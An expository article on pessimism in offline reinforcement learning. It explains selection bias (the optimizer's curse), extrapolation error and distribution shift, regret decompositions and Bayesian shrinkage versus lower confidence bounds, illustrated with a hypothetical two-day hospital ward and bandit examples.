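# Pessimism in Offline Reinforcement Learning: Selection Bias and Distribution Shift

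## Learning from a fixed dataset, and two ways its value estimates mislead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that bring in as much reward as possible. Usually the program learns by acting, observing what follows and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead gets a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results. It must use these data to produce a rule for future decisions, without trying the rule out during training. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning.

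Learning from a fixed dataset is useful in medicine because a partly trained program can't be allowed to treat patients, but hospitals already hold the treatment histories of real patients, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used the records of 3,070 intensive-care patients to learn a daily steroid dose. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, describes a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients that learned when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. The study projected that the odds of death would have been 19% lower if its model had guided the timing. This figure is an estimate of what would have happened under decisions that the doctors often did not make, and the problems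 with offline learning come mostly from estimates of this kind.

### The vocabulary, on one small ward

Suppose a ward treats 200 patients for two days. All arrive in the same condition, and the doctors give half of them a low dose of a drug and the other half a high dose. By the second day each patient is either stable or worse, and the doctors give each a second dose. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not.

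| Day and state | Dose | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, admitted | low | 100 | 80 stable, 20 worse on day 2 |
| Day 1, admitted | high | 100 | 60 stable, 40 worse on day 2 |
| Day 2, stable | low | 70 | 63 survived (90%) |
| Day 2, stable | high | 70 | 56 survived (80%) |
| Day 2, worse | low | 60 | 30 survived (50%) |
| Day 2, worse | high | 0 | no record |

A *state* is a description of the situation when a decision is made. In the example here, the states are "admitted", "stable" and "worse". In the sepsis study, a state consists of 17 facts and measurements covering 24 hours. An *action* is one of the available choices. Zhang and colleagues used ten, ranging from no steroid to more than 400 mg a day. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the data, in this case the way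 the doctors chose treatments.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action there and then following a given policy. On day 2, the Q-values are the survival rates. Suppose the policy gives everyone the low dose on day 2. Then the day 1 Q-value is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 for the low dose and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 for the high dose.

That calculation followed no individual patient through both days. It took the chance of each next state and put in the current estimate of what that state is worth. Estimating a Q-value in this way, from the immediate reward plus an estimate for the next state, is *bootstrapping* (no relation to the resampling method of the same name in statistics). In Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this type, the update is

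$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, and $\gamma$ a discount factor, at most 1, that shrinks later rewards. The ward uses $\gamma = 1$; the sepsis study used 0.99. Note the maximum: the program values the next state by the action that looks best there.

*Coverage* is how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a policy would visit. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, divide how often the policy would meet each pair of state and action by how often the pair occurs in the data, and measure coverage by the largest such ratio. A policy of low doses on both days would give 80% of patients the low dose in the stable state, compared with 35% in the data, so its ratio is about 2.3, which is good coverage. A policy that gives the high dose to patients who are worse has an infinite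 ratio because the ward never did this, which makes the high dose an *unsupported action* in that state.

Many of the examples to come are simpler than the ward. A *bandit* is a decision problem with only one state. Each action (or "arm", after the slot machine) yields a random reward around some average, and the choice has no effect on what comes next, so there is no bootstrapping. The obvious way to use past data is the *greedy rule*, which picks the arm with the highest average recorded reward. The value estimate is misleading even when the data include every arm.

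### Selection bias

Suppose three arms are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives this example, and its title has become the usual name for the effect, in which the option with the highest noisy estimate is worth less, on average, than its estimate.

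Each of the three estimates is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero. This holds for the chosen arm if it is chosen before the estimates are seen. The greedy rule chooses afterwards, and an estimate that is too high makes its arm more likely to be chosen. In Smith and Winkler's smallest example, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. Three of the four equally likely combinations contain at least one high estimate, so the maximum estimate is one unit too high three times in four and one unit too low otherwise. Its average error is +0.5.

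Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers any unbiased estimates. Write $v$ for true values and $\hat v$ for estimates, let $c$ be the chosen option and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b .$$

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than $c$. The last term is zero on average, since $b$ does not depend on the estimates. So the first term, the overestimate of the chosen option, is zero or more on average.

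The size of the effect depends on the number of options and the noise in their estimates. For options of equal value, Smith and Winkler put the average overestimate at 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. If three treatments all have a survival rate of 50% and each has been given to 25 patients, the standard error of each estimate is 10 percentage points, and the best-looking treatment will appear to have a survival rate between 58% and 59% on average. With 2,500 patients per treatment, the average overestimate falls below one percentage point. Errors that all the options share do less harm, because they raise or lower every estimate together and don't change the ranking.

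The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. When the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the greedy rule picks the best option 73% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original article's figure of 0.22, which came from a simulation error. The overestimate shrinks much more slowly than first reported as the true values get further apart, and it is still 0.21 when they are spaced two standard deviations apart.

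An overestimate does not always lead to a bad decision, though. With three worthless arms, the greedy rule overestimates the value of its choice by 0.85, but no other choice would have done better. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, makes the same point about decision trees, where the naive estimate of the total is too optimistic but the decisions behind it may be sensible. A bad choice is more likely when some arms have much less data than others. Jiang and Xie describe a bandit in which one good arm has plenty of data and a poor arm has very little. The poor arm's average varies widely, so it may come out highest by chance, and the greedy rule then picks it despite all the evidence for the good one.

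Here, "selection bias" means only the upward error that comes from picking the highest estimate. The term's older and more common meaning in statistics concerns how the data were gathered. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, left out patients with no record of steroid treatment, so their sample differs from sepsis patients at large. Doctors also tend to give strong drugs to the sickest patients, which can make a good drug look deadly. Both problems are serious for anyone who learns from medical records.

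### Distribution shift

In the ward example, no patient who was worse on day 2 received the high dose. A program that kept a separate entry for each state and dose could leave that entry blank. Programs for realistic problems cannot work this way, because 17 measurements combine into far more states than any hospital will ever record. They instead fit a function, usually a neural network, that returns a value for every state and action, including pairs that aren't in the data. Suppose it returns 0.95 for the high dose in the worse state, when the true survival rate would be 0.30.

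Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this *extrapolation error*, meaning an unrealistic value for a state-action pair missing from the data. They point out that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad when the data contain no similar cases. The broader term, *distribution shift*, refers to the difference between the states and actions in the data and those that the learned policy meets. Some shift is unavoidable, since a policy can only improve on the doctors by doing something different. Levine and colleagues distinguish two problems it causes. When the new policy is used, it leads to states that the old one seldom reached. During training, the states all come from the records, but the update takes a maximum over a set that can include actions that do not.

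The second kind of error spreads to other states through bootstrapping. In the ward's worse state, the high dose now looks best, which raises that state's estimated value from 0.50 to 0.95. On day 1, the low dose's estimate therefore rises from 0.82 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91, and the high dose's from 0.74 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.92. The high dose now ranks first on day 1, even though the dataset has 100 patients for each dose there. The learned policy starts everyone on the high dose, which makes twice as many patients worse as the low dose would, and then gives those patients the high dose again. The estimated survival rate is 92%, but the true rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. Low doses throughout would have saved 82%.

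Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write the general rule as a recursion. If $\zeta_k(s,a)$ is the total error of a Q-value after $k$ rounds of updating, and $\delta_k(s,a)$ the new error made in the latest round, then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

Each round of updates carries back errors from the next step's value estimates and adds new ones. Discounting does little to shrink them. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error ten steps ahead keeps about 90% of its size if the transitions are deterministic, and a new error of $\delta$ in every round can add up to $100\,\delta$. Training never directly reduces $\delta$ for state-action pairs outside the data, because the dataset has no outcomes to compare their estimates with.

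Extrapolation has no built-in tendency to err upward. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the upward bias comes from the maximisation, which selects whichever errors happen to be high. The optimizer's curse therefore applies here too, and the two problems overlap. But more data affects them very differently. Treating more patients with the same doctors will reduce the noise in the ward's 90%, 80% and 50% figures but will never fill in the empty row. Kumar and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a standard algorithm on records of an expert controlling a simulated running robot. The learned policy's actual returns were negative while its estimated values were enormous, and adding more of the same records did not close the gap.

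### Why trying the action corrects the estimate

An online learner with the same mistaken 0.95 would soon correct it. It would give the high dose to the next patients who got worse, about seven in ten of them would die, and the learner would lower its estimate. The day 1 values would then fall through the same bootstrapping that had inflated them. Online learning corrects overestimates because the learner tries the actions it overvalues, though on a ward those trials harm patients. Correcting underestimates takes deliberate exploration, because the learner otherwise avoids actions that look bad. Offline, neither error is corrected, but the policy acts on an overestimate, whereas an underestimate at most makes it miss a better action. This asymmetry is much of the intuitive case for pessimism.

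Fujimoto and colleagues directly tested how much it matters that an agent can try actions itself. They trained two copies of one algorithm side by side on a simulated hopping robot. One copy acted and learned, while the other learned from the same data but never acted. The passive copy did worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the active copy's stayed stable.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to 57 Atari video games and found the same general failure, but the passive copy strongly overestimated some actions in only about 12 of them. On a subset of four games, they had the passive copy bootstrap from the active copy's values. This removed the overestimation relative to the active copy, but the passive copy still failed in all but the easiest games. They conclude that the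 root problem is fitting a flexible function to data with too few examples of the alternative actions, and that bootstrapping amplifies it. When the active copy took more random actions, the passive copy did better relative to it.

Lowering value estimates in offline learning helps only if it lowers them for the right actions. A policy can fail because the estimates rank actions wrongly, even when no estimate is wildly inflated.

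### What a correction has to settle

Suppose four patients received treatment A and all survived, while 100 received treatment B and 70 survived. The greedy rule selects A because its observed survival rate is 100%, compared with 70% for B.

A *prior* is a set of beliefs about an option's value before seeing its data. The *posterior mean* is the option's average value under those beliefs once they are updated with the data, and Smith and Winkler propose choosing by it to correct for the optimizer's curse. If the prior makes every survival rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the posterior mean is 83% for A and 70% for B. A *lower confidence bound* is an estimate minus a margin, chosen so that the true value is very probably at least as high as the bound. At the 95% level, the bound is 47% for A and about 62% for B.

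The *worst case* is the value of an option in the least favourable world that is consistent with the data. For a treatment C that nobody has received, no record rules out a survival rate of zero, so its worst case is zero, while its posterior mean under the same prior is 50%. Conservative Q-learning, the method Zhang and colleagues used, lowers the values of such poorly recorded actions during training. *Regret*, finally, is the value of the best available option minus the value of the one chosen. If the true survival rates of A and B are 60% and 70%, and there is no other treatment, choosing A means a regret of 10 points, however high or low its estimate was. (Ben-Haim uses the word for the disappointment itself, the estimate minus the true value.)

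With the same 104 records, the posterior mean selects A and the lower confidence bound selects B. Both correct the greedy rule, but they lead to acting on evidence from different patients. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the error to correct is a highest estimate inflated by luck or a value estimated without data, and how large the correction should be.

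## Separating the loss due to selection from the loss due to missing data

The size of an overestimate does not reliably indicate how much harm it does. Choosing among three worthless treatments can produce an inflated forecast but no regret, while one invented survival rate on the ward led to 16 additional deaths per hundred patients. Choosing a correction therefore requires tracing regret back to the errors that caused it. Two results from 2020 show how to do this for a single choice among options and for policies that act over several steps.

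### Overestimates and underestimates do unequal harm

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, consider anyone who picks the option with the highest score. The score can be a plain average, an average minus a penalty, or any other stand-in for the true value. As in the proof of the optimizer's curse, write $v$ for true values, $\hat v$ for scores, $c$ for the chosen option and $b$ for the best one. Their Theorem 1 bounds the regret:

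$$v_b - v_c \;\le\; \min_x\big[(v_b - v_x) + (v_x - \hat v_x)\big] \;+\; \max_x\,(\hat v_x - v_x).$$

The proof is short. For any option $x$,

$$v_b - v_c = (v_b - \hat v_x) + (\hat v_x - \hat v_c) + (\hat v_c - v_c).$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because no option has a higher score than $c$. The last bracket is the overestimate of the chosen option, which can't exceed the largest overestimate of any option. Dropping the middle bracket leaves an inequality that holds for every $x$, including the one that makes $v_b - \hat v_x$ smallest. Splitting that difference into $(v_b - v_x) + (v_x - \hat v_x)$ gives the theorem.

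The minimum is small if at least one option is nearly as good as the best and its score is not much too low, while the maximum is small only if no option has a score that is much too high. Suppose a hospital compares 20 treatments and correctly estimates that the best one has a 70% survival rate. If its estimates for the other 19 are all far too low, it still picks the best treatment and loses nothing. But if it estimates 80% for a single treatment with a true rate of 30%, it picks that one and loses 40 points. Underestimating the best treatment does little harm when there is a close substitute. If the best is estimated at 55% and another with a true rate of 68% is estimated correctly, the hospital picks the second and its regret is two points.

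The bound is exact when the chosen option is also the most overestimated one. Take treatments A and B again, with true survival rates of 60% and 70% and observed rates of 100% and 70%. The minimum is 70 − 100 = −30 points, the largest overestimate is 40, and their sum is the actual regret of 10. In other cases the bound is too high, because it counts the largest overestimate even if that option still ranks too low for anyone to choose it. (Buckman and colleagues' own example of equality has two options worth 0 and 1, both with a score of 1. It works if the tie goes to the worthless option. Their appendix sends it to the other one, which would make the regret zero.)

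The options can also be whole policies. The ward has three states and two doses, so there are eight policies that assign one dose to each state. With 100 states and ten doses there are $10^{100}$. Buckman and colleagues argue that in most real tasks bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and there are too few data to estimate the value of most of them accurately. Some bad policies will then have very high estimates, and the greedy rule will probably choose one. This argument is about typical problems and is not part of the theorem. The argument is weaker when the data come from varied behaviour, because they then provide information about many policies.

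### Tracing the loss through the steps of a policy

Theorem 1 gives each policy a single score, which hides where in the policy the error arose. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, work with the error at each time step $h$:

$$\iota_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_h + \hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h = s,\, a_h = a\big] - \hat Q_h(s,a).$$

Here $\hat Q_h$ is the estimated Q-value, and $\hat V_{h+1}$ is the estimated value of the next state under the learned policy. The local error $\iota_h$ (the Greek letter iota) compares an estimate with the value it should have had, given the estimates for the next step. It is negative when the Q-value is too high. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy, $\hat\pi$ for the learned one, and $\hat Q_h(s,\pi)$ for the estimated Q-value of the action that $\pi$ takes in $s$. Their Lemma 3.1 is then

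$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = \underbrace{-\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

To derive it, put the learned policy's estimated value $\hat V$ between the two true values:

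$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = (V^{\pi^*} - \hat V) + (\hat V - V^{\hat\pi}).$$

At the first step, $\hat V - V^{\hat\pi}$ equals that step's local error plus the gap between the estimated and true values of the next state, averaged under the learned policy. That gap splits the same way at each later step until the end, where no gap remains. So $\hat V - V^{\hat\pi}$ is minus the expected sum of the $\iota_h$ along the learned policy's path.

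We unroll $V^{\pi^*} - \hat V$ the same way, but along the best policy's path. This gives the sum of the $\iota_h$ along that path, plus an extra term at each step because $\hat V$ values a state by the learned policy's action, not the best policy's. These extra terms make up the optimisation error. Under the greedy rule they are never positive, since the greedy action has the highest estimated Q-value.

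On the ward, the network estimated 0.95 for the high dose in the worse state, but the correct value was 0.30, so $\iota = -0.65$ there. We assume that the other day 2 estimates and the transition rates are correct. The day 1 estimates of 0.91 and 0.92 are inflated too, but they follow correctly from the day 2 estimates, so their local errors are zero and the mistake enters the lemma only once. Under the learned policy, 40% of patients reach the worse state and then get the high dose, so the spurious correlation is 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26. The best policy gives only low doses and so never uses the wrong estimate, which makes the intrinsic uncertainty zero. The optimisation error is (0.91 − 0.92) + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.95) = −0.10. The three terms add up to 0.16, the difference between the survival rates under the best policy (82%) and the learned policy (66%).

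Overestimates therefore cause loss in the states the learned policy visits, and underestimates cause loss in the states the best policy visits. Jiang and Xie restate the lemma for discounted problems and conclude that a greedy learner needs data covering both policies. Requiring data on the best policy is reasonable, since nobody can learn a good policy without information about it. But the learned policy depends on chance in the data, so nobody knows beforehand which states and actions the data must cover. Theoretical work usually assumes good coverage of every policy the learner might produce, which can be impossible. If each sequence of actions leads to its own state, then ten actions and five steps give 100,000 paths, and at least one path has a coverage ratio of 100,000 or more no matter how the records are spread.

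### Why choosing from the same data matters

Jin and colleagues illustrate the spurious correlation with a bandit whose rewards have normally distributed noise. A bandit has only one step, so an arm's local error is its true mean minus its recorded average, and the spurious correlation is the overestimate of the chosen arm's mean.

Suppose we choose an arm using one set of records and estimate its value by its average in a separate set. That estimate is unbiased because the errors in the second set did not affect the choice, so the spurious correlation averages zero over repeated datasets. The greedy rule uses the same records to choose the arm and estimate its value, so the spurious correlation no longer averages zero.

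The intrinsic uncertainty, by contrast, averages zero even under the greedy rule, because the best arm doesn't depend on the recorded data. In a bandit, selection alone therefore makes the sum of the lemma's first two parts positive on average, but this sum is only an upper limit on the loss. For three arms with true mean reward zero and unit noise, the spurious correlation averages 0.85, the optimisation error averages −0.85, and the regret is zero.

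Splitting the data can make the forecast independent of the choice. A hospital can choose a treatment using half of its records and estimate the survival rate from the other half, and that estimate will be right on average. But splitting doesn't improve the choice, which now rests on half the data. Problems with several steps have a further dependence, because the estimated value of the next state may come from the same records as the estimated probability of reaching it. Jin and colleagues remove this dependence in one version of their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, by using a separate part of the data for each time step. They still subtract a penalty, because the policy still picks the actions with the highest estimates.

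### Equal data on every option

Suppose three treatments are each tested on 25 patients, and 15, 13 and 11 of them survive, giving observed survival rates of 60%, 52% and 44%. A hospital that picks the treatment with the highest rate introduces selection bias, because part of that treatment's lead is probably luck. Subtracting 16 points from each rate gives 44%, 36% and 28%. This makes the forecast for the chosen treatment more cautious, but the hospital still picks the same one.

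Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a family of rules that score each arm by its average plus $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records for that arm. A rule is pessimistic if $\alpha$ is negative, greedy if it is zero and optimistic if it is positive. If $n$ is the same for every arm, all of these rules choose the same arm. Buckman and colleagues note that Theorem 1 leads to the same conclusion, because subtracting a constant from every estimate lowers the largest overestimate by that constant and raises the minimum by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change.

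A pessimist can therefore remove the disappointment that Smith and Winkler described without changing any decisions. The penalty can change the choice only if it differs between options. Penalties can differ even when counts are equal, because a margin that also uses the observed spread of outcomes will be wider for a treatment with more variable results. In a task with several steps, a constant penalty per step favours policies that finish early, unless every policy takes the same number of steps.

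### One fixed policy and no choice to make

Suppose there is no selection. The hospital has already decided to give the high dose to patients who get worse, and only wants to know what survival rate to expect. It compares no options, so it can't choose one because its estimate is too high by chance. But the ward still has no record of patients in this state receiving this dose.

The neural network returns 0.95, which is 0.65 too high. Another common method, inverse propensity weighting, weights each recorded reward by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of taking it. All 60 recorded patients received the low dose, which the new policy never gives in this state, so every weight is zero. The estimate is therefore zero, which is 0.30 too low.

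*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the bias of this estimate is the negative of the reward that the policy would earn, on average, from unsupported actions. The sign of the bias therefore depends on how the analyst codes the reward. If survival counts as 0 and death as −1, the true value of the high dose is −0.70, but the estimate from the same records is still zero, which is now 0.70 too high.

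Data from more patients treated in the old way would not help. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) treats the difficulty as a failure of identifiability, meaning that different answers can be consistent with the same data. Two otherwise identical hospitals might never have given the high dose to such patients, though it would save 30% of them in one and 95% in the other. The hospitals' records follow the same distribution, so any estimator has the same average in both and can't be unbiased in both. An analyst can instead report a range. If the ward gives the high dose only to the sicker patients, survival is between 72% and 92%, depending on whether that dose saves none or all of them. Narrowing the range requires assumptions from outside the records, for instance about how much outcomes can differ between similar cases.

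### Unlimited data on some actions and none on others

Suppose the ward treats a million patients and prescribes as before. Sampling noise nearly disappears from the five recorded rows of the table, but if the network returns 0.95 for the missing row, the greedy rule will still choose the high dose for patients who are worse.

Sachdeva and colleagues show that, even with infinite data, choosing the policy with the best inverse-propensity estimate can lose up to the full range of rewards times the largest share of unsupported actions that any candidate policy takes. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose the data cover the good policy fully, while the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time, each with a true reward of −1. These actions contribute −0.6 to the bad policy's value, but the estimate counts them as zero.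 The bad policy is therefore estimated at −0.1, which ties it with the good one even with infinite data.

The problem goes away if we add 1 to every reward. The good policy is then worth 0.9 and the bad one 0.3, which match the estimates. Counting a missing reward as zero, which was the most optimistic assumption on the original scale, is now the most pessimistic. Anyone who relies on an estimator's default handling of missing data makes an assumption like this without choosing it.

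Pessimism about missing data can also be wrong. Xiao and colleagues describe a bandit with some good arms and some bad ones, where the behaviour policy played some arms often and rarely played the rest. If the frequently played arms include at least one good arm and no bad ones, the lower confidence bound picks a good arm, while an optimistic rule picks a bad arm with hardly any data. The optimistic rule does better if the policy frequently played all the bad arms and rarely played the good ones. The data can't show which case holds, because the difference lies in the arms with little data.

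### How far uneven coverage explains the harm

A simple reading of these cases is that selection makes overestimates harmful and uneven coverage determines where they are largest. We can test this reading on a bandit with two arms, whose expected rewards are 0.5 and 0. The noise in each reward has a standard deviation of one, and the dataset has 100 records in total. The results for the greedy rule are as follows.

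| Records on good arm | Records on poor arm | Chance of choosing poor arm | Average regret | Average overestimate of chosen arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.6% | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 99 | 1 | 31% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 99 | 31% | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Comparing even and uneven data supports this interpretation. With the same number of records, uneven coverage raises the regret about fiftyfold. When the poor arm has only one record, it is chosen because that record happened to show a high reward, and a penalty for scarce data would usually prevent the mistake.

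When the good arm has the single record, the same regret has a different cause. The estimate for the poor arm is nearly correct, and the greedy rule chooses that arm only when the good arm's one record happens to be low. The large overestimates in that row mostly occur when the rule chooses the good arm, when they do no harm. A penalty for scarce data would increase the regret. Neither the average regret nor the average overestimate shows which of the two situations a learner is in.

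The symmetry disappears when there are ten poor arms instead of one. If each poor arm has a single record and the good arm has 99, the greedy rule picks a poor arm about 97% of the time. If each poor arm has 99 records and the good arm has one, it does so about 37% of the time. The first rate is higher because overestimating any of the ten poor arms can do harm, whereas in the second case the harm comes from underestimating the one good arm. So the reading works best where good options are few and well recorded, as one would hope for in data from competent doctors.

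Overestimates can do harm even when the typical estimate is too low. Buckman and colleagues ran a greedy method on a grid of 64 squares, where rewards averaged 0.75. For actions with no records, they filled in a random reward between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5. The greedy method picks the action with the highest estimate, so a few high values among those filled in are enough to mislead it. Their theory predicts that the method will do badly when a nearly deterministic policy collected the data, because many entries are then missing, and their results followed that pattern.

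Large errors can also occur where coverage is good, because a function too simple to represent the true values can be wrong even about actions with many records. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, notes that more data cannot reduce this bias, though it can reduce random noise. A penalty based on the number of records would be smallest for actions with many records, even when their estimates are biased in this way.

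Some error can remain on average even when the choice is independent of the estimates. The argument for a zero average required unbiased estimates, and we cannot get one for an unsupported action without further assumptions. Suppose the ward's doctors toss a coin, before looking at any estimate, to choose the dose for patients who are worse. The estimate is right for the low dose and 0.65 too high for the high dose, so the average overestimate is 0.325. The greedy rule always picks the high dose, so its overestimate is 0.65. Half of that error comes from selection, and the other half remains when the choice does not depend on the estimates.

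## Correcting for selection by shrinking estimates toward a prior

Suppose for now that every option has some data and each estimate is unbiased, so selection is the only problem. Smith and Winkler propose choosing the option with the highest posterior mean, which accounts for the luck that probably helped the highest estimate. If the prior and the assumed distribution of the errors are right, the chosen option's value equals its posterior mean on average.

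### Why the disappointment disappears

Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$, $\hat v$ the full set of estimates, and $m_i = \mathbb{E}[v_i \mid \hat v]$ the posterior mean. Let $c$ be the option with the highest $m_i$. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an online tutorial on Smith and Winkler's paper, gives a proof with three main steps.

1. Given the estimates, every $m_i$ is a fixed number, so the identity of $c$ is fixed too.
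2. The average true value of $c$, given those estimates, is $\mathbb{E}[v_c \mid \hat v] = m_c$, by the definition of a posterior mean.
3. Averaging over all the sets of estimates that might have come up gives $\mathbb{E}[v_c - m_c] = 0$.

The choice introduces no bias because it uses only information that $m_c$ already takes into account. By contrast, the errors of an ordinary unbiased estimate average to zero when we hold the true value fixed and redraw the data. This doesn't match the situation of the person choosing, who has the estimates but doesn't know the true values.

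Posterior means also lead to better choices. Let $g$ be the option that the greedy rule picks from the raw estimates. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[v_c - v_g] = \mathbb{E}[m_c - m_g] \ge 0,$$

because no option has a higher posterior mean than $c$. The inequality holds just as well if $g$ comes from any other rule that uses the same data, including one that subtracts a penalty. With the right prior, then, no penalty can improve the average result. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, choose greedily from posterior means for this reason, since they judge a method by its average performance over many problems drawn from the prior. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports both theory and experiments that favour the greedy choice over pessimism by that standard.

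### How far to shrink

Suppose the true values have a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and each estimate is the average of $n$ observations whose noise has a standard deviation of one. The estimate then has a noise variance of $1/n$. Bayes' rule weights the estimate and the prior mean by the inverses of their variances, which are $n$ and $1/\tau^2$, so the posterior mean is

$$\frac{n}{n + 1/\tau^2}\,\hat v \;=\; \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2 + 1}\,\hat v .$$

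If the prior mean is $\mu$ instead of zero, the same factor multiplies the difference $\hat v - \mu$. The prior has the same effect as $1/\tau^2$ extra observations, all equal to the prior mean. With $\tau = 1$, the factor is 0.5 for one observation, 0.8 for four and 0.99 for 99.

We can check the theorem on three options with one observation each and $\tau = 1$. The raw estimates have a variance of 2, with 1 from real differences between the options and 1 from noise, so the highest estimate averages $0.85 \times \sqrt 2 = 1.20$. The option with that estimate has an average true value of 0.60, so halving the estimate gives the right forecast.

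For particular true values, though, the halved estimate can be too high or too low. If all three options are worth zero, the highest raw estimate averages 0.85, and half of that is still 0.42 too high. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the average overestimate is only 0.07, according to Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time. Halving then gives a forecast of about 1.5 for an option that is nearly always worth 3. These errors cancel only if each kind of case occurs as often as the prior implies.

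If every option has the same prior and the same number of records, the factor is the same for all of them and the ranking doesn't change. With unequal counts, the ranking can change, and it can depend heavily on the prior. A uniform prior favoured treatment A, with four survivors out of four, over treatment B, with 70 out of 100. Suppose instead that earlier treatments for the disease had survival rates averaging 65%, with a standard deviation of five points. A beta distribution (the standard prior for a success rate) with that mean and spread carries as much weight as 90 patients. Exceptional treatments are rare under this prior, so four survivors are weak evidence that A is one. The posterior means become 66.5% for A and 67.6% for B, and the hospital picks B.

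### A thousand actions

Buckman and colleagues illustrate the case for pessimism with a bandit that has 1,000 actions, each paying 1 or 0. One action succeeds 99% of the time, and the dataset has 10,000 records of it. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time and have one record each.

About ten of the 999 bad actions succeed on their only try, so their average is 1. The chance that none do is $0.99^{999}$, or about 4 in 100,000. The good action has almost certainly failed at least once in 10,000 tries, so its average is slightly below 1. The greedy rule therefore picks a bad action in more than 99.99% of datasets, with a regret of 0.98.

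Buckman and colleagues correct for selection bias by choosing the action with the highest lower bound, and shrinking the estimates toward a prior also works. Under a uniform prior on each success rate, the posterior mean after $s$ successes in $n$ tries is $(s+1)/(n+2)$.

| Action | Tries | Successes | Raw average | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10,000 | about 9,900 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
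| Bad, lucky | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Bad, unlucky | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The good action would lose only if it had fewer than 6,667 successes, which is more than 300 standard deviations below the expected number. Choosing the action with the highest posterior mean therefore picks the right one, without a penalty for uncertainty.

It does so despite a poor prior. The uniform prior implies an average success rate of 50%, but 999 of the 1,000 actions have a rate of 1%. The estimate for a bad action that succeeds in its only try is therefore 0.67, when the true rate is 0.01. The choice is still correct because the good action's success rate happens to be above two thirds. If that rate were 60%, the same calculation would pick a lucky bad action in nearly every dataset, with a regret of 0.59. A lower confidence bound would still find the good action, because the 95% bound after one success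 in one try is only 5%.

### When the prior or the noise model is wrong

A prior that is too wide removes only part of the selection bias. In the example with three options and $\tau = 1$, someone who believed that $\tau = 3$ would multiply the raw estimates by 0.9 and forecast 1.08 for an option worth 0.60. As the prior gets flatter, the posterior means approach the raw estimates and the whole bias returns. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people usually err in this direction, because those who know little about the options tend to choose a prior wider than the true spread.

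A prior centred too high causes a different problem, because shrinkage then raises low estimates. Suppose a hospital expects treatments to have an 80% survival rate and gives that belief the weight of ten patients. A new treatment has one recorded patient, who died, so its posterior mean is 8/11, or 73%. Another treatment, with 70 survivors out of 100 patients, gets 78/110, or 71%, so the hospital picks the new one. Choosing by a lower confidence bound would avoid this error, because the new treatment's bound is zero.

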